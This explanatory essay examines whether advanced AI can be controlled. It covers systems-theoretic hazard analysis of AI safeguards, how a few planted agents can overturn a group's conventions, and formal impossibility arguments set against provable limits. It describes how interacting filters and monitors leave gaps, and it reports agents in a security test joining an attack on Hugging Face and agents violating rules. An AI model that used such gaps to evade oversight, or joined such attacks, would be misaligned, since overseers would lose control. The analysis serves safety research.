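The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed a method for finding such gaps. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains that she sees safety as an emergent property, which depends on how people, machines and their surroundings interact. A system can therefore be unsafe even when every part works as designed. For example, a train's door sensor may correctly report that the doors have closed to within a centimetre, and the driver may correctly set off, while a passenger's coat is caught in the gap.

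*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes the control loop at the centre of Leveson's method. A controller decides what to do, an actuator carries out the decision and changes the controlled process, and a sensor reports the result to the controller. On the train, the driver is the controller, the door motor is the actuator, the doors are the process, and the door sensor is the sensor. An accident happens when the loop fails to enforce a constraint, for example that the train must never move while somebody is caught in the doors.

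An analyst who uses the method starts by listing the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. She then draws the control loops and asks, for each action a controller can take, whether it would be dangerous to take it, leave it out, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. Finally, she looks for what could cause each mistake. The best remedy is to redesign the system so that the dangerous state can't occur.

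*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies this to advanced AI. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the abilities and independence of the model in use. In this loop, the developer can be treated as the controller and the model as the process. The developer acts by granting or withdrawing permissions, which access software enforces, and uses tests and activity logs to learn what the model can do and has done.

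It would be dangerous for the developer to give the model access to company servers before she knows how capable it is. She might do so because of poor feedback. If the only test result is a time horizon between 11 and 270 hours, she can't tell whether the safeguards are strong enough. She could wait for a better measurement, or choose safeguards that would be adequate for a model at the top of that range.

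The safeguards can also interfere with one another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists input filters, output monitors and identity checks among the processes that determine whether an AI system is safe, and argues that studying each alone could miss how they interact. Suppose the identity check gives trusted customers a looser filter, and the monitor reviews only requests that the filter has flagged. Each rule seems sensible, but together they leave almost no checks on someone who steals a trusted account.

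This method doesn't require a complete model of the AI system, because the analyst can treat it as one box in a larger diagram. But the method can't prove that the whole is safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) acknowledges that no such analysis can guarantee finding every hazard. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the approach will be as useful for AI as for other technologies, and warns that people may mistake a system that has passed a detailed analysis for a safe one. People also disagree about many of the harms AI might do, whereas engineers agree that a plane crash is a loss.

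### Conventions among AI agents

Rules and limits designed for one agent may fail when many agents interact. In July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's investigation.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied a much simpler kind of group behaviour. In each round of a game, two agents from a group of 24 each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

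Every group came to use a single letter, although nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group. Groups as large as 200 agents also reached agreement. This took about 15 rounds per agent with three of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested.

Some letters won much more often than tests of single agents would suggest. When Llama-3.1-70B could choose only Q or M, a new agent picked M 50.8% of the time, no different from a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups settled on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to earlier rounds. They almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches in a row, they leaned towards M, and by the third round they picked it 56% of the time. Each extra M made M more likely to match in later rounds, so the small preference grew until every agent used it.

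A convention is an attractor, so most groups kept theirs indefinitely if left alone. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many were needed to convert the whole group. In the table, the stronger convention is the letter groups tended to choose on their own.

| Model | Group size | Agents needed to overturn the stronger convention | Agents needed to overturn the weaker one |
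|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama-3.1-70B needed no outside agents to give up the weaker letter, because its groups abandoned it by themselves.

A developer could change a group's convention by placing a few agents in it, without changing the others or understanding how they work, and an attacker could do the same. In the experiment, the number required varied from one agent in 48 to two thirds of the group, and nobody could have worked it out by testing one agent alone. The experiment used only letters, random pairings and groups in which every agent ran on the same model, so it doesn't show how easily a minority could spread a harmful practice among agents with different jobs.

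### Is inexact control good enough?

meanderingmoose is right that rewards and penalties are inexact. A reward improves the score, which may differ from what the developer wants, and a penalty depends on how the agent weighs it. But limits can be exact about the options they remove. A program without a network connection can't send an email, and nobody needs a model of the program to know this. The cost is that it can't send useful emails either. People who want an agent to book flights or write software for them have to leave it enough freedom to do other things too.

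Whether inexact control is good enough depends on how much harm one failure can do and whether anyone can reverse it. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one violation in *N* independent tasks is

$$1-0.999^{N},$$

which is 63% for 1,000 tasks and over 99.99% for 10,000. A company can live with this if the violation is an order from the wrong supplier, because an accountant can cancel it. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96% of violations at least mentioned the rule in the model's stated reasoning, so a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing them. The same failure rate would be unacceptable if one violation could shut down a power grid.

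Human law is also inexact, but societies can tolerate this because most crimes do limited harm and leave time to respond. An AI agent that acts quickly, copies itself and works on thousands of computers at once could cause widespread harm before anyone can respond.

Combining several imperfect methods can make serious failures much rarer. If training, monitoring and access limits each fail to stop one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three fail on the same actions, one in ten still gets through. Developers therefore need to test the safeguards together, using attempts designed to defeat all of them.

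## Do impossibility proofs show that advanced AI cannot be controlled?

Tests can show that a set of safeguards usually works, but not that it always will. Some researchers argue that it is mathematically impossible to guarantee that safeguards on advanced AI will never fail, and a few conclude that nobody will be able to control it. Most of their arguments start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

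### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, such as whether they ever delete a file, not the text of their code. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it does.

The proof builds on a result from 1936, when Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a checker that always knew whether a program would ever delete a file. She could take any program *T* that doesn't touch files, and any input *I*, and write a new program:

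```
run T on input I
delete a file
```

The new program deletes a file if and only if *T* stops. Anyone with the checker could therefore find out whether *T* stops. No procedure can do this for every *T* and *I*, so the checker can't exist. The proof also works for other behaviours, with a different second line. If a program that runs for ever and does nothing lacks the behaviour, the second line runs a program that has it. Otherwise, it runs one that lacks it.

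Even a short program can be very hard to check. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and deletes a file if it finds one. To know whether it ever deletes the file, one has to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742. Other programs are easy to check, such as one that only prints "hello" and so deletes nothing.

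### From the theorem to superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this proof to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than the most gifted people. They define containment as a strategy that stops the AI from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They prove that no single procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof uses the same two-line program, with "harm people" as the second line.

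To reach the conclusion in their title, they assume that a superintelligence could run any program, that the state of the world could supply any input, and that the AI can harm people. On these assumptions, there may be no procedure that sorts all the inputs of even one AI into harmful and harmless. But the two-line program has this problem because its author made harm depend on whether *T* stops. An AI that can run any program need not act on the results in that way. A laptop can also run any program, and its owner controls it by choosing what to install and what to connect it to.

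Their definition of containment also requires the strategy to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A checker that sometimes blocks harmless programs too is much easier to build. For example, it could approve only programs whose text contains no command to delete a file. This checker would wrongly reject a program that deletes a file only if 1 equals 2, but it would never approve one that deletes a file, provided programs have no other way to do so. People would lose some useful programs as a result.

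Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might, at best, reduce the error rate to any level above zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues did not make this concession. They argued that containment was impossible, whereas the published version refers to "total containment".

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers". For a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can identify it for every number of states. In 2021 the leading five-state candidate was known to run for 47,176,870 steps, but researchers did not know whether about 40 other machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the candidate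 is the five-state busy beaver. Alfonseca and colleagues explain that the theorem allows a solution for any particular size, but the methods must become more complex without limit as the size grows. They infer that a superintelligence, which would be vastly larger, would be even harder to check. This is plausible for a program that nobody designed to be checked.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But people can often use feedback to control a system whose behavior they cannot predict.

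### Full control and perfect safety

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) combines results from computer science with many non-mathematical arguments. It distinguishes four types of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger wants it to stop.

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
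| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and drives to a gym, because exercise would do her good |

Yampolskiy argues that no arrangement provides both control and safety. If people stay in charge, they may give harmful orders, and if the AI decides what is good for them, they are no longer in charge. Control and safety do conflict at the extremes, but a passenger with implicit control of a self-driving car can stop it when she likes without much danger, so she has a good deal of both.

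He concedes that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable, and that some control of other systems may be possible. His conclusion is about the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He thinks people would have only one chance to control it, and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake. This is hard to accept literally. A developer who cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 0.1% has made people much safer, even without a guarantee.

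Yampolskiy also quotes a "theorem" that nobody can control all advanced AI everywhere. Even if one AI were provably safe, somebody could remove its safeguards and distribute copies. This is a serious worry about what people might do, but it doesn't bear on whether the developers could control the original AI.

### Programs that come with a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, but a developer can still write one program together with a proof of what it does. This is control of creation, because the developer can choose a program she knows how to check instead of having to judge whichever one she is given.

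Here is a program that controls a heater:

```
repeat once a minute:
    p = the power that the calculation recommends
    if p is not a number from 0 to 2, then p = 0
    set the heater to p kilowatts
```

The program never sets the heater above 2 kilowatts, because *p* is a number from 0 to 2 when the last line runs and no other line changes the heater. This proof holds whatever the calculation is, even a neural network with billions of weights or a program that can run any other program. A developer can therefore guarantee one property without any model of the part that makes the decisions, contrary to meanderingmoose's claim that partial control needs a complete model.

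The proof assumes that the hardware works and that the calculation can't reach the heater or rewrite the program by some other route. It also covers only the heater's power. If the calculation never finished, the heater would stay at its last setting, within the limit, while the room became far too hot or too cold.

Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such proofs can help with superintelligence, because it would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Neither rules out a proof in itself. The heater's limit holds for every possible input, and in 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C, which is a general-purpose language. It is much harder to specify what people want from an AI.

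### Building AI from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI systems from parts and operations that provably have a wanted property. If *S* is the set of acceptable states, and two operations *f* and *g* each turn acceptable states into acceptable ones, then so does one followed by the other:

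$$f(S)\subseteq S\ \text{ and }\ g(S)\subseteq S\quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(S))\subseteq S.$$

A developer can use a few such operations to build an endless variety of systems that all have the property. But this works only for properties that still hold when systems are combined. For example, two heaters that each provably stay within 2 kilowatts can still overload a circuit that carries only 3 kilowatts.

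Melo and colleagues also describe a filter. Let *M* be any AI model that always finishes, *M*(*i*) its output for input *i*, and *J* a judge function that gives 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for others. The filtered model is

$$M'(i)=\begin{cases}M(i)&\text{if } J(i,M(i))=1,\\ o^{+}&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *o*<sup>+</sup> is a harmless substitute that the judge accepts. The heater program works this way, with zero as the substitute.

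The model has to finish because the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. Developers of language models ensure this by cutting off each answer after a fixed number of tokens. An agent, however, runs the model again and again, and a judge that sees one answer at a time can miss what the answers do together. For example, a judge that blocks payments over £1,000 would allow ten payments of £900. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to stop too. One of their methods is a counter that forces it into a final state. Another is to give it a goal such as

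$$U(t,s)=R(s)-C(t),$$

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s* and *C*(*t*) is a cost that grows with time until it exceeds any reward. The counter is much more reliable, because the cost stops only an agent that really pursues *U*, and training may produce one that doesn't.

If a system must stop and has finitely many inputs, someone could in principle check them all, but this is rarely practical. A network that reads black-and-white pictures of 28 × 28 pixels has 2<sup>784</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>236</sup>. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that the number of cases is closer to 2<sup>80</sup>.

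Building from proven parts doesn't seem to help much with the dispositions of trained systems. Every addition and multiplication in a neural network may be provably correct, but whether the network deceives people depends on billions of weights together. The filter is more promising because it works whatever is inside the model, but its judge is hard to define. "At most 2 kilowatts" can be defined in one line, whereas nobody has a formal definition of deception or harm. Melo and colleagues assume that a suitable judge exists and acknowledge that defining one is the main difficulty in practice.

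A developer can train a second model to judge the first model's outputs, and some companies already filter outputs this way. The developer can then prove that every output passed the second model, but not that the second model judged them correctly. For trained systems, proofs are therefore most useful for limits that people can state exactly, such as how much money an agent may spend or which computers it may contact.

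### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof about a program may no longer apply once the program changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes this objection to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He accepts that one can check a fixed, finite system, though this may take an impractical amount of computing. However, he points out that a self-improving AI will not stay fixed.

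He proves a version of Rice's theorem for such systems. If a rule for updating programs makes some safe programs unsafe, then under some technical conditions no procedure can tell, for every program, whether an update will leave its safety status unchanged. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

This conclusion goes further than the theorem. A program that prints 1, then rewrites itself to print 2, then 3, and so on never stops changing, but it obviously never deletes a file. The heater's calculation could likewise replace itself every night with a better one it had designed, and the 2-kilowatt limit would still hold as long as the updates couldn't change the last two lines. Gumbau Mezquita would probably say that such a system has given up some generality. That's true, but it has given up only the freedom to remove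 its own limit. He also states that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

He argues that using another AI as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to verify a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor. But this applies only if the supervisor must verify everything the AI might do. A narrower check can be much simpler than the system it checks, as the line that checks the heater's power is far simpler than the calculation that sets it.

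### Would selection defeat control?

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues on different grounds that control is impossible. Remmelt Ellen has explained Landry's argument in forum posts under the name Remmelt. The argument concerns machinery that learns and maintains itself without human help, and it has five premises.

1. The AI makes, repairs and replaces its own parts, from software to factories.
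2. Controlling the effects of these parts takes a feedback loop. The AI has to sense what they do to their surroundings, model the consequences, compare them with what people need, and correct any error.
3. The parts affect their surroundings in far more ways than this loop can track. Monitoring one piece of code takes more code, which has effects of its own.
4. Some of the untracked effects help the parts that cause them to last or spread, so those parts become more common even if nobody planned it.
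5. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. Making computer chips, for example, takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals.

Landry and Remmelt conclude that selection will gradually change the Earth until people can't live on it. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. Both also make the weaker claim that nobody could ever reliably put an upper limit on the risk.

One forum commenter objected that a well-aligned and very capable AI would notice this danger and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. Remmelt replied that this assumes the AI can track and correct its own effects, which contradicts the third premise. The commenter also suggested that such an AI could use error correction to keep its design intact almost forever. Remmelt answered that error correction works well for a flipped bit, because the correct value can be recovered from spare copies,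 but that errors become harder to define at higher levels, such as when a goal has shifted slightly.

Another commenter pointed out that the machines could operate elsewhere in the solar system. Remmelt compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island, since a population doesn't decide things as one and some of the machines would stay. The same commenter asked why machines couldn't learn to leave the Earth alone, as infants learn to use a toilet. Remmelt replied that infants depend on their parents and can do only local damage, while these machines would not depend on people.

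Remmelt (2025), in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, also answers people who expect machine evolution to be slow, arguing that code can spread between machines much faster than genes spread between animals. He adds that selection acts through everything the machine's parts physically do, while a control loop acts only through what the machine computes.

The third premise seems true, but the conclusion needs more than that. Suppose a harmful type of part leaves a fraction *s* more copies in each generation than the others do, and the control system removes a fraction *r* of them. Relative to the others, its numbers are multiplied in each generation by

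$$(1+s)(1-r).$$

If *s* is 1%, removing 1% of the copies makes the type slowly rarer, since 1.01 × 0.99 is 0.9999. The control system can miss 99% of the copies and doesn't need to track the other parts. But if it never detects the type, *r* is zero, and a type that starts as one part in a million makes up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which would take less than four years for software that copies itself daily.

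Much therefore depends on whether there will always be harmful types that the control system can't detect. A change large enough to make the Earth uninhabitable should usually affect something measurable, such as temperature or atmospheric oxygen. The AI could respond to that measurement without tracing every cause, because requisite variety concerns only disturbances that reach the property the AI is trying to protect. But it might still respond too late, or miss a poison that nobody thought to measure.

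The human body faces a similar problem. It can't track everything its roughly 30 trillion cells do, and a cell that divides too freely has an advantage over its neighbours. Yet the body usually prevents cancer for decades. But it often fails eventually, which supports Remmelt's concern about long periods.

Even over unlimited time, disaster isn't certain if the risk falls fast enough. A constant risk of 1% per century makes disaster certain eventually, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the total never exceeds 2%. The second commenter seems right to call the argument a plausible scenario rather than a logical proof.

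### Guarantees and control

The theorems limit what anyone can guarantee about programs in general, but controlling a system doesn't require a guarantee about how it would behave if left alone. For example, no procedure can determine for every pattern in the Game of Life whether it will die out, but a player who can delete cells can clear the grid at any time.

A guarantee can also exist without much control. The heater's owner can be sure it will never exceed 2 kilowatts, but this doesn't help her keep the room at 20 degrees, which requires feedback.

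Feedback can't help if the first error is irreversible. Yampolskiy's demand for certainty therefore has some merit for a superintelligence, even though Rice's theorem doesn't show that control is impossible. If a single failure could be final, it makes sense to look for proofs that the system will stay within the few limits people can define exactly, and to build it so that those limits hold whatever its other parts do.
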